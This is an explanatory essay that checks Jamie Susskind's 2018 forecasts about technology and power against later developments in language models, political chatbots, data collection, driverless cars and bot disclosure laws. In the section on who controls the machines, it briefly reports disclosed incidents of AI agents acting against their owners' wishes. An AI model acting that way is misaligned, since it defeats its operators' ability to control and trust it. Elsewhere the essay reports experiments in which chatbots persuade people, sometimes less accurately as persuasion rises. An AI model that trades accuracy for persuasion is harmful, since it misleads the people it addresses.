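# Jamie Susskind's 2018 technology predictions and what happened after large language models

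## What did Susskind predict in 2018, and what did he later revise?

Jamie Susskind is a British barrister who practises commercial, employment and technology law and has held fellowships at Harvard and Cambridge. In 2018 Oxford University Press published his book *Future Politics: Living Together in a World Transformed by Tech*, about how digital technology would affect power, liberty, democracy and justice. His father Richard and brother Daniel also write about technology and work, but their forecasts are separate from his.

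Susskind wrote the book about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns to continue text by training on vast amounts of it, and can therefore converse, write and code. Few people outside research laboratories were thinking about these systems in 2018, so his forecasts are a fair sample of what a well-informed outsider could predict without having them in mind.

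### Three trends and three kinds of power

Susskind's argument starts from three trends, which he listed in a Carnegie Council podcast interview on September 14, 2018, *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind*. "Increasingly capable systems" are digital systems that do tasks once thought to need human intelligence or creativity. His examples were lip-reading, transcribing speech, reading emotions, chess and Go. "Increasingly integrated technology" means computing inside buildings, appliances, clothes and bodies, which blurs the line between online and offline. In an "increasingly quantified society", devices record more and more of human life as data, including what people say, where they go, and what they like and feel. The trends interact because sensors in everyday objects gather the data, capable systems interpret it, and the same objects can then act on the result. Together, the three trends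 produce what Susskind calls the digital lifeworld.

Susskind argues that all this is political because whoever controls the technology gains power over the people who use it. He divides that power into force, scrutiny and perception-control.

Force means limiting what people can do. His usual example is a self-driving car that will not break the speed limit. Its passenger cannot choose to speed and risk a fine, as a human driver can. In an essay from about 2019, the Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, he borrows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's comparison that a locked door differs from a door with a "do not enter" sign. Rules written in code can also adapt, so the car's limit might change with the weather, the time of day or who the passenger is.

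Scrutiny means watching people. People who know they are being watched behave more cautiously, and anyone who holds detailed data about a person can influence them more easily. Perception-control means filtering what people see of the world, as search engines and news feeds do. Susskind compared it to running a meeting, where the surest way to prevent a change is to keep it off the agenda.

On page 89, in a passage that a later reviewer quotes, Susskind argues that these powers will gather over time in the hands of the state and the large technology companies. He restates the whole argument on page 361, which E-International Relations' *Review* of the book reproduces. People in the twentieth century argued over how much of collective life belonged to the state and how much to markets and civil society. In future, he thought, they would argue over how much of it powerful digital systems should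 control, and on what terms.

According to E-International Relations, Susskind expected technological unemployment on such a large scale that society might have to give up "the paradigm of work", that is, employment as the source of income, status and meaning. He also expected ownership of algorithms, data and AI systems to become concentrated, a process he called the wealth cyclone. He described two ways politics could end in the more distant future. A small, technologically enhanced class might pull so far ahead that people stopped recognising one another as equals, or superintelligent machines with a will of their own might take control of human affairs.

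### What he expected, and how firmly

Apart from the philosophy, the book and the talks around it contain a handful of expectations that events can bear out or contradict.

| Area | What Susskind expected | Already visible in 2018 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Systems match or beat people at more and more tasks, with no slowdown "in the next few years" | Chess, Go, speech transcription | A plateau in the early 2020s |
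| Breadth of AI | Separate systems for separate tasks; general AI still far off | Yes, this described the field | One system that handles many unrelated tasks |
| Bots in politics | Bots debate as well as people or better, with faces and voices, and crowd citizens out | Crude slogan bots, early deepfakes | Capable bots, but a public debate that people still dominate |
| Data | Devices capture ever more of life; 40 zettabytes of data by 2020 | Fast growth | Slower growth, or laws that cut collection |
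| Perception | Platforms filter more of what people see and decide who may speak | Yes, in news feeds and search | Platforms losing or giving up that control |
| Physical objects | Cars and appliances enforce rules by themselves | Digital locks on copyrighted music and film | Slow adoption, or drivers who keep the final say |
| Work and wealth | Mass job losses; ownership of productive technology concentrates | Large technology firms, but no mass job losses | Employment that holds up as AI spreads |

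One early reviewer noted that Susskind admitted that what he said about the future would almost certainly be wrong, but argued that the possible consequences still deserved study. The reviewer thought he badly underestimated how long self-driving cars and smart homes would take to spread, because a product can be technically possible but remain an expensive novelty for years.

Susskind was more cautious about AI than the book's reputation might suggest. He told the Carnegie Council interviewer that he was not really writing about AI overlords, though these "might happen in due course". His subject was the period before that, when specific people still control the machines. In the Berggruen Institute essay he wrote that the world was not "even close" to electing robots or submitting to a single superintelligence. As a conservative basis for planning, he proposed assuming that AI would keep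 developing in a range of narrow domains. That assumption was also a forecast, and one easier to prove wrong than most of his others.

He was less definite about democracy. He said citizens might vote on several policies a day by phone, lend their votes to experts, or let an AI system vote for them hundreds of times a day based on data about their lives. He called this kind of direct democracy possible, "if not necessarily desirable". Asked whether algorithms would narrow people's choices, he said the answer was yet to be determined, which can't be scored as right or wrong.

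### Telling a forecast from a description

Susskind covers so much ground, with so many qualifications, that it is easy to credit him with whatever happened next. Four questions guard against this: whether the claim was already true in 2018, whether it could have turned out false, what had happened by the end of 2024, and where things stand now, in late 2026.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a good example of scrutiny as a form of power, but it cannot confirm a prediction in *Future Politics* because it became public before the book came out. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that used the data of millions of Facebook users to target voters. The Guardian report on the harvested profiles is dated March 17, 2018, according to the references in Su-ming Khoo's review *The Digital Republic* (2023). In September 2018, Susskind was already using the case as an illustration, telling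 the Carnegie Council interviewer that "we saw" it in the last election. A reviewer who returned to the book in May 2026 nevertheless found that many of its predictions had become tangible realities, and gave the scandal as one of the confirmations. The reviewer's other examples, the privacy risks of India's Aadhaar identity system and misinformation on WhatsApp, were also familiar controversies by 2018.

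Much of what now reads like prediction in Susskind's early material likewise described what was already happening. He said in 2018 that 72% of résumés were never seen by a person, and that algorithms already helped decide who got a mortgage or insurance. If automated hiring is widespread in 2026, that is growth in a practice he had described as current.

Whether a claim could have failed depends mostly on dates and quantities. "Not going to slow in the next few years" has a rough deadline, and a stall in AI research around 2021 would have proved it wrong. The claim on page 89 that power will concentrate "over time" has neither a deadline nor a measure, so no result by a given date could disprove it. A reviewer in E-International Relations objects that Susskind treats the future as something already taking shape and pulling the present towards it, and so plays down older conflicts that might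 turn events another way. Forecasts made like that are extrapolations. They often come true because the trend was already under way, and they deserve credit mainly where the forecaster also got the speed, scale or mechanism right.

The end of 2024 is a useful date for judging the predictions because six years had passed by then, a generous reading of "the next few years", and ChatGPT had been publicly available for two of them. A second, more recent date is needed because AI has changed so fast since then that a verdict from 2024 may no longer hold.

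### From forecasting to governing

Susskind's second book on the subject, *The Digital Republic: On Freedom and Democracy in the 21st Century*, appeared in the summer of 2022 and contains much less prediction. In 2018 he had spoken of powers that would become far more profound as technology advanced. Launching the new book that July in Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022), he described a new and strange form of power already "in our midst" and asked how to make it answerable.

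Susskind built his 2022 book around digital republicanism, which he had already described on pages 206 and 207 of *Future Politics* as one of several theories of freedom. It holds that the people in control of digital technology should never have arbitrary power over anyone else. "Republicanism" here refers to a tradition going back to Rome whose followers object to kingship itself, even when the king is kind. It is unrelated to the American party. Susskind applied the principle to Elon Musk, who was trying to buy Twitter in 2022. He said the trouble was "the idea of Elon Musk", a private individual on whose goodwill public debate would depend.

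He sets republicanism against what he calls market individualism, the belief that society works best when individuals pursue their own interests and the state does little beyond protecting property and contracts. In Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly* (2022), he gave online consent as the clearest example. Websites ask each user to agree to the use of their data, as though individuals could protect themselves alone, which he calls the consent trap in the book. Khoo quotes his remark that meaningful consent would be impossible even if every consumer were a trained lawyer, and notes that he had made much of this argument in *Future Politics*.

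Under the programme's four principles, law should preserve the democratic state, reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology, make powerful technologies reflect the values of the people who live under them, and avoid giving the state too much power in the process. The last principle responds to his 2018 forecast that governments, as well as companies, would gain from technology.

The main legal instrument is the enforceable standard. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that a right to sue does little good when the harm is collective. If social media platforms together erode democracy, no single citizen can show much of a loss in court. A standard could require a large platform to have, for example, adequate systems for removing misinformation about vaccines. The company would choose the method, and a regulator would judge whether it was good enough. He conceded that this test is vague, but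 said that law has many vague tests that courts make more precise over time.

Susskind would also give professional duties to people who run social media platforms or write algorithms that decide on jobs and mortgages. A barrister who breaks the code of conduct can be fined or lose the right to practise, and he saw no reason why people in technology should have fewer duties than a pharmacist. According to the Irish Times, the book also proposes certification, inspections, transparency about operations, and liability that rises with risk. Susskind wants "deliberative mini-publics" too, groups of citizens who hear evidence and debate a question much as a jury does. He suggested to Bristol Ideas that one might examine a proposed merger between technology companies. He also wants governments to employ people to anticipate problems.

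Critics objected mostly to the citizen panels. Adam Cohen of the New York Times liked the book and thought many of its proposals could do a lot of good, but in the excerpt in Book Marks' *The Digital Republic* he finds some of them, especially the panels, better suited to "the ivory tower". Charles Arthur's review in the Guardian also discusses the panels, and Literary Hub's *What The Reviewers Say* classes it as a pan. Susskind's best evidence is Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion. He says that research on such bodies shows a high rate of success, and he wants them to supplement legislatures, not replace them. The Irish case supports him only in part, because abortion is a single moral question on which most adults already have a view, while merger reviews and algorithm audits arrive constantly and depend on technical detail.

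Khoo finds Susskind "oddly ambivalent" about public intervention for someone so opposed to market individualism. She thinks his ideal of non-domination, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is too far from the struggles of people who live under domination. She also sees large technology companies as only one part of a failing information system, which suffers too from people who spread falsehoods for gain and from distrust of institutions. If she is right, a regulator could curb the platforms and still leave much of the problem in place.

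One clear forecast from this period is on record. Susskind told the Mishcon de Reya audience that a global set of rules on AI or social media, agreed by China and the United States, was "not going to happen in our lifetime". He expected a patchwork of national laws, with other countries copying the European Union and the United States. A global agreement could prove him wrong in any year, but nobody will be able to confirm the forecast for decades.

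Machine-written text hardly features in any of this, although ChatGPT's release was less than five months away. When Susskind listed the technologies the book covers for Bristol Ideas, he named big data and algorithms, robotics and artificial intelligence, social media, and blockchain. His AI examples at the Mishcon de Reya event were systems that sort and recognise people, such as face recognition that fails on darker skin and voice recognition that fails on regional accents. The reviews by Khoo and The Irish Times mention no discussion of text generation. This is a little odd, because he had been more alert to the subject in 2018, when he warned that bots would out-argue citizens and wrote a newspaper essay on the danger that December. By 2022 his attention had moved to the companies that own the platforms.

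### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT's arrival did not lead Susskind to publish new forecasts. In April 2023 he was making the same case as before in almost the same words, saying in Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023) that the problem was "the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk". The paperback of *The Digital Republic* came out that June with a new subtitle, *Taking Back Control of Technology*.

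Susskind responded most fully to the new systems in a Financial Times article in spring 2023, *We need a much more sophisticated debate about AI*. More than a thousand public figures had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of certain AI systems, and on the same day the British government had published a white paper promising very light regulation. Susskind granted that reasonable people held both views and offered four ways of thinking that he believed each side should accept. The first was that arguments about regulation go wrong when they focus on one crisis, company, person or technology, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. He argued that good rules should rest on assumptions general enough to outlast "the next big thing".

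This is sensible advice to legislators. The Irish Times had pointed out that some of the draft laws discussed in *The Digital Republic* had already changed by the time the book reached reviewers, and a statute written around GPT-4 would also have aged quickly. It also helps explain why he saw no need to revise. A theory about unaccountable power in general applies equally well to a news feed and a chatbot, which is a strength in a legal framework but a weakness in a forecast, because it can't be disproved by any particular chatbot.

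Susskind came closer to changing his mind in two podcasts from 2024. Panopticon's *Regulation of AI (feat. Jamie Susskind)* (2024) came out on March 15, just after the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. The hosts, from Susskind's own barristers' chambers, said in their introduction that existing legal tools were struggling to keep up. Susskind went further in HSF Kramer's *Public Law Podcast Episode 16*, a later discussion of what to expect from the new Labour government. He said that the regulation of AI would be "conceptually" quite different from what had come before, and that the concepts people had used to govern executive power might no longer be adequate. He added that this did not make AI ungovernable. In 2022 he had mostly recommended borrowing from medicine, law, finance and food hygiene, but by 2024 he was less sure that the old models could be adapted, at least where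 governments themselves use AI.

Since then his public work on technology has been mainly in the courts. His chambers' online profile (11KBW, *Jamie Susskind*) records that he appeared for the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, in a 2025 case against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and advised the communications regulator Ofcom on its investigation of an online suicide forum. It lists no book after *The Digital Republic* and no article from 2025 or 2026.

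Susskind has therefore left several of his 2018 claims unrevised. He has published no new view on mass job losses or the wealth cyclone; his 2022 discussion of jobs was about algorithms that choose whom to hire. He has not publicly returned to his warning that bots would crowd citizens out of political debate, although the technology he had in mind now exists. In his account of democracy, he replaced AI systems that vote on a citizen's behalf with citizen panels. He has neither withdrawn nor defended the assumption that AI would advance one narrow domain at a time.

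## Did AI become as capable as he expected, and did chatbots harm democracy?

Susskind based his 2018 case for rising capability on a short list of tasks that computers had recently learned, from lip-reading to board games. His most striking example was Go. At the NEXT19 conference in September 2019, he said that within 18 months people had gone from thinking a machine victory impossible to thinking the machines unbeatable. By then AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had won 100 games in a row against the version that beat the human masters. He concluded from cases like these, in the Carnegie Council interview, that the trend would not slow in the next few years.

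He was right about that, but AI progressed differently from what his examples suggested. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. A lip-reading system and a transcription system each needed their own training data and engineers. Anyone extrapolating from these systems would expect a growing number of separate machines, as Susskind did when he proposed planning for AI that advances in narrow domains. He could not have inferred from them that one model, trained to continue text and then made much larger, would translate, write code and generate arguments about tax policy without separate training for each.

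This works because text covers so much of what people do. A model predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment better if it has learned some chemistry or law. Researchers found that predictions improved in a regular way as they added data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, three months before the Carnegie Council interview. It had about 117 million parameters, and engineers had to retrain it for each task, so even someone following the research closely could easily have missed its importance. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote passable paragraphs on almost any subject. GPT-3 brought a larger change in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, and a user could describe a task in ordinary English, add a few examples, and get a reasonable attempt without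 any retraining. OpenAI then used people's ratings of answers to train its models to follow instructions, and in November 2022 it released one of them as a chatbot called ChatGPT.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, gives an example of what language models could do by mid-2026. It describes how Claude, a language model from Anthropic, moved about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, supervised by one engineer.

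AI progress shows no sign of slowing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated the length of software tasks that models complete half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Susskind's forecast about the trend therefore held at the end of 2024 and holds more strongly now. His assumption about narrow domains was already wrong by 2024.

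### The chatbot that took a doctors' exam

One of Susskind's examples shows how far the technology of 2018 was from what followed. He told the Carnegie Council interviewer that a British chatbot "was said to have passed the general medical examination". In an essay reprinted in The WorldPost's *Weekend Roundup*, he wrote that the bot scored 81% while human doctors averaged 72%, and used these figures to suggest that bots would one day debate better than people.

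The chatbot belonged to Babylon, a British company that sold video appointments with doctors and a symptom checker. The examination was the MRCGP, which British doctors take to qualify as general practitioners. Babylon explained the score in its paper *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The team used 15 practice cases for the exam's written knowledge test and 36 for its clinical skills test, and counted an answer as right if the correct disease was among the program's top three suggestions. The program got 13 of the 15 (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 (75.0%), and the average of those percentages is about 81%. The 72% was the average pass mark over five years, not the average score of human doctors. Razzaki and colleagues also wrote that their result did not show that the system could pass the full examination.

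Doctors disputed the claim at once. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, called it "dubious" because Babylon had used revision questions that might not match the real paper (Pulse, *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is 'on par' with GPs*). In *Paper Review* (2018), the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera objected that Babylon had run no statistical tests and had left out cases its program did not cover, a choice the doctors did not have. He found only one clear head-to-head comparison, on 30 cases from an earlier study. The program's first suggestion was right in 70.0% of those cases, compared with 75.3% for the doctors, but the program did better when the top three suggestions counted.

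Susskind's example of machine learning, the chatbot that he said had "learned from enormous amounts of data", relied mostly on doctors' knowledge, entered by hand. Medical experts drew the network that linked diseases to symptoms and risk factors, and estimated how likely each symptom was with each disease. The program combined those estimates to work out the most probable cause.

According to Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), investors valued Babylon at $4.2 billion at its peak, but most of the business became insolvent in August 2023, and the parts it had sold by that October brought in less than $7 million. Its contract with the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust ended eight years early, after only 5,000 people had registered in a city of 300,000, according to an LSE account. A former Babylon manager told Sifted that the technology "ended up never working", but other former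 staff blamed reckless expansion and losses on every patient, so the collapse is only weak evidence about medical AI.

General-purpose language models later did what Babylon had advertised, though the first attempt failed. In *Trialling a Large Language Model (ChatGPT) in General Practice*, Thirunavukarasu, Hassan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT scored about ten points below the usual pass mark. In *Performance of leading large language models in May 2025*, Armitage (2025) gave similar questions to four newer models, and the weakest scored 95%. All three teams took questions from GP SelfTest, the Royal College's revision bank, but scored the answers differently.

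| System | Questions | Score | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon, 2018 (Razzaki and colleagues) | 15 written-test cases, right if in the top three | 86.7% | 72%, average pass mark for the whole exam |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 (Thirunavukarasu and colleagues) | 674 written-test questions | 60% | 70%, average pass mark for the written test |
| OpenAI's o3, May 2025 (Armitage) | 100 written-test questions | 99% | 73%, average of doctors who answered the same questions |

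Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) found in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark of the American medical licensing exam without specialised training. In 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, compared three general models, none of them built for medicine, with two AI tools made for doctors. The general models gave better answers to 100 real questions from physicians, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Someone who expected AI to progress one narrow domain at a time would have predicted that the medical tools would do better.

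High exam scores don't guarantee good results in practice. In Pulse's *AI models outperform GPs in MRCGP-style exams*, the Royal College's chair pointed out that the knowledge test is only one of three parts of the MRCGP, and that the others assess consultations and work with patients. A trial published in Nature Medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and let some of them consult a language model. The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that could use any source. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the right details from people.

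### Did bots crowd people out of politics?

Susskind came closest to forecasting the chatbot era in *Chatbots Are a Danger to Democracy*, a New York Times essay published on December 4, 2018. Most political bots at the time repeated slogans. When asked about the midterm elections, Mitsuku, a prize-winning conversational bot, said it had never heard of midterms. But Susskind described a newer kind of bot that learned to reply "using probabilistic inference from large data sets", which is a fair short description of a large language model.

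He thought such bots would become so fast and fluent that people would stop taking part in debate. He asked who would bother to join one against "a thousand digital adversaries", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Security Risks of Chatbots* (2018). In his essay for The WorldPost, he added that the wealthy would probably own the most capable bots, so their interests would take up more of the discussion. He also wrote there that bots might instead nudge people towards more constructive and better-informed debate.

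Neudert (2018) had published a similar warning that August in *Future elections may be swayed by intelligent, weaponized chatbots*, and Schneier's *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* (2020) predicted that text generators would fill political debate with bots arguing with other bots. Mind Matters' *Should robots run for office?*, a sceptical reply to an excerpt from Susskind's book, argued that if bots become cheap enough for everyone to own, there will be more noise but each bit of it will have less effect, because human attention is limited.

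As evidence that bots already mattered, Susskind cited estimates that they produced about a fifth of tweets on the 2016 American election and a third of Twitter traffic before the Brexit referendum, and started 60% of online talk about a caravan of Central American migrants in 2018. These numbers are shaky. In *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (2016), Philip Howard and Bence Kollanyi found that fewer than 1% of accounts sent almost a third of the referendum messages they sampled, but those accounts may not all have been bots, since some people also post obsessively.

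Other counts depended on software that guesses from an account's behaviour whether a person runs it. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested a popular program of this kind on 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be bots or people. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), they reported that it misclassified people as bots and bots as people. Even an accurate count of bots would not measure their influence, and Schneier wrote that the best analyses found no effect of bots on the 2016 result.

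By 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections, anyone could use a capable language model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), examined 78 cases of AI-made political content that Wired magazine had collected from that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. Both results are evidence against a flood of AI fakes in 2024. They are weaker evidence about Susskind's bots, because they cover only content that somebody noticed, and a fluent bot in a comment thread may pass for a person.

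Experiments provide much better evidence that chatbots can change minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and instructed 19 language models to persuade them on 707 political issues. A typical conversation took nine minutes. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved almost 12 points on a 100-point scale towards the position it argued for. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

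Some details differ from what Susskind expected. He stressed messages tailored to each voter, but giving the models personal information added less than half a point on average. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, though the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Persuasive models are also not limited to the wealthy. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. That raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

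An experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues more closely resembled a real campaign. They had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with larger shifts among people who had opposed that candidate, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The comparison is rough because the experiment's figure measures strength of support, while the advertising figure measures vote choices.

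These experiments measured how persuasive chatbots were, but not their effect on an election. The volunteers had agreed to a conversation and heard one side of the argument. A real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents could use chatbots too. Vargiu and Nai therefore call the effect in real political settings unclear.

Susskind was right that bots would become fluent and persuasive. His prediction that they would drive people out of public debate remains unproven. He imagined swarms of bots in public, but the best evidence is about private conversations between one person and one bot.

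### Which disclosure rules became law

In the 2018 essay, Susskind proposed that every chatbot be listed on a public register and always state that it is a bot and who controls it. He also suggested limiting how many times a day a bot could post and how often it could reply to the same person. "Moderator-bots" would challenge doubtful claims, and platforms would remove bots that failed to produce a recognised source within seconds.

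Disclosure is the only one of these ideas to have made much progress. Susskind supported Senator Dianne Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Bill, which would have made American platforms require labels on bots, but Congress did not pass it. California's governor signed a narrower law in September 2018. It took effect on July 1, 2019, and bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Its sponsor, Robert Hertzberg, had also wanted to make platforms responsible for finding undisclosed bots. He said in an interview quoted beneath *Security Risks of Chatbots* that this duty would have made the law meaningful.

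The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect by covering chatbots in general. Providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, this duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Neither law creates a public register of bots or limits how often they can post.

Disclosure is also a weaker remedy than it looked in 2018. Schneier argued that it works only against legitimate campaigns, since covert operators will ignore it. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the election studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did. A bot can still be convincing even when a label stops it from passing as a person. Limits on posting would not help in a private conversation that the user started.

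### Who controls the machines

All of Susskind's remedies assume that each bot has an owner who can make it obey the rules. He told the Carnegie Council interviewer that algorithms were ultimately under the control of their owners and operators, even when those people did not understand how they worked. In The WorldPost he wrote that if even the best engineers cannot explain a system's decisions, there is a strong argument for keeping it out of public administration. He gave no date for when human control might end. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by the middle of that month. A system with a known owner can therefore still act against that owner's wishes.

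## Did data collection and platform control over perception grow as he expected?

Susskind gave very few of his predictions both a date and a number. In one that had both, he wrote that by 2020 there would be "at least 40 zettabytes of data in the world" (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), equal to more than 3 million books for every living person. E-International Relations quotes this prediction from page 61 of *Future Politics*.

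The figure matches a forecast the market research firm IDC made nearly six years before his book came out. In *The Digital Universe in 2020*, a report sponsored by the data storage company EMC, Gantz and Reinsel (2012) expected 40 trillion gigabytes of data in 2020, or more than 5,200 gigabytes per person. Divided among 3 million books, that is about 1.7 megabytes each, roughly the size of a long novel in plain text.

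Gantz and Reinsel counted everything that people and machines created, copied or consumed in one year, including television pictures that nobody saved. Susskind's phrase "in the world" makes the figure sound like an amount of stored data. Later estimates show that the difference matters. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* (2021) covers 2020 itself, and Larini's *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (2026) gives a rate for 2025 that works out at about 218 zettabytes over the year.

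| What the estimate counts | Total (zettabytes) | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2020: data created, copied or consumed (Gantz and Reinsel) | 40 | 5.2 terabytes |
| Data created or copied in 2020 (IDC) | 64.2 | 8.2 terabytes |
| The part of it kept into 2021 (IDC) | under 1.3 | under 165 gigabytes |
| Capacity of all storage devices in 2020 (IDC) | 6.7 | 860 gigabytes |
| Data generated in 2025 (Larini) | about 218 | 27 terabytes |

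The 40-zettabyte figure was too low by more than a third as a forecast of yearly data production, partly because the pandemic moved work and entertainment online. But it was far too high as a count of the data that existed, since all the world's storage devices together could have held only a sixth of it. IDC also changed its methods between the two reports, so the comparison is approximate.

Data volume is a poor measure of surveillance. Larini estimates that only a tenth of the data generated is original, and the most revealing records are tiny. A year's transcript of someone who speaks 16,000 words a day would take up about 35 megabytes as plain text, less than a few minutes of high-definition video. Susskind's more important claim, which he made to the Carnegie Council, was that records of people's lives would survive in "permanent or semi-permanent form", and that could be true even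 if the world discarded 98% of its data.

### Who keeps the records

The best official evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. In December 2020 it ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Amazon and TikTok's owner, to explain what they did with personal data. Its staff reported in September 2024 that the companies had engaged in "vast surveillance" and could keep the data indefinitely. The companies held information about people who had never used their services, including information from data brokers, and some companies did not delete all of a user's data when asked. They also fed personal data into algorithms and AI systems, and gave people little or no way to opt out.

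This supports Susskind's description of a society that records its members more than his forecast that recording would grow. The companies were answering questions sent two years after his book came out, and targeted advertising had paid for this kind of collection long before 2018. He did not emphasise that AI developers would find a new use for material people had already published.

OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. People had written those pages for other readers, often years earlier, so collecting the text did not require sensors. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their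 data.

Chatbots then produced a more intimate kind of record. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to OpenAI's own study. Only 1.9% of messages in the study concerned relationships or personal reflection, but at that volume this is nearly 50 million a day. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

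These records can also remain after a user deletes them. In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted chats, which it had to do until September. In December 2025 Meta began, in most countries, using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them.

Susskind expected people to grow more cautious when they knew that someone was watching, but many chatbot users tell a company's computer things they might not tell a friend. He was right about how much personal information companies would hold, but he underestimated how much of it people would volunteer.

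### Glasses, taxis and the speed limit

Computing has moved only partly from the phone into the everyday objects that Susskind had in mind. IDC later forecast that 537.9 million wearable devices would ship in 2024, but most of these are earphones and watches that work with a phone, and manufacturers shipped about 1.2 billion smartphones that year. Meta's camera glasses have found a market. The Humane AI Pin, a badge designed to replace the phone, went on sale in April 2024, and its maker shut it down ten months later. Brain implants remain experimental. Most people still enter the digital lifeworld through a phone, so the reviewer who thought such products would spread more slowly than Susskind expected was right.

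Susskind's example of the car that will not speed is easier to test. He said the car also would not park illegally and would pull over for the police. In his NEXT19 talk, he asked the audience to imagine rushing to hospital in a car whose code prevents it from speeding. Varghese (2026), in *Jamie Susskind. Future Politics*, calls the autonomous vehicle "already a reality fully or partly".

Susskind's expectations have been partly met. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was operating in 14 American cities by September 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to report that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. Passengers cannot make these cars go faster, but taxi passengers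 never controlled the accelerator, so they lose much less freedom than an owner whose car overrides their commands. The cars also don't always follow the rules, and San Francisco gave Waymo's fleet 589 parking tickets in 2024.

For people who drive themselves, European legislators considered almost exactly the technology Susskind described and chose a weaker version. Under EU rules, every new car sold since July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. The European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* explains that the driver "is always in control" and can easily override the system. In one version, the system cuts engine power at the limit until the driver presses harder on the pedal. Drivers can also turn it off for the rest of the journey, according to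 *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European road safety group ETSC. Because drivers can still choose to speed, the system is closer to a sign than to a locked door in the comparison Susskind borrowed from Lessig.

The newer requirements tend to involve monitoring the driver. Since July 7, 2026, new cars must also warn distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Such monitoring is closer to what Susskind called scrutiny than to force. His prediction that cars would enforce the law by themselves has come true for a growing taxi service but not yet for ordinary motorists, for political as much as technical reasons.

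### Do feeds change what people think?

Susskind's third form of power, perception-control, combines the claim that platforms choose what people see with the claim that these choices affect what people believe. The first was plainly true in 2018. Researchers have since tested the second by changing the feeds of real users.

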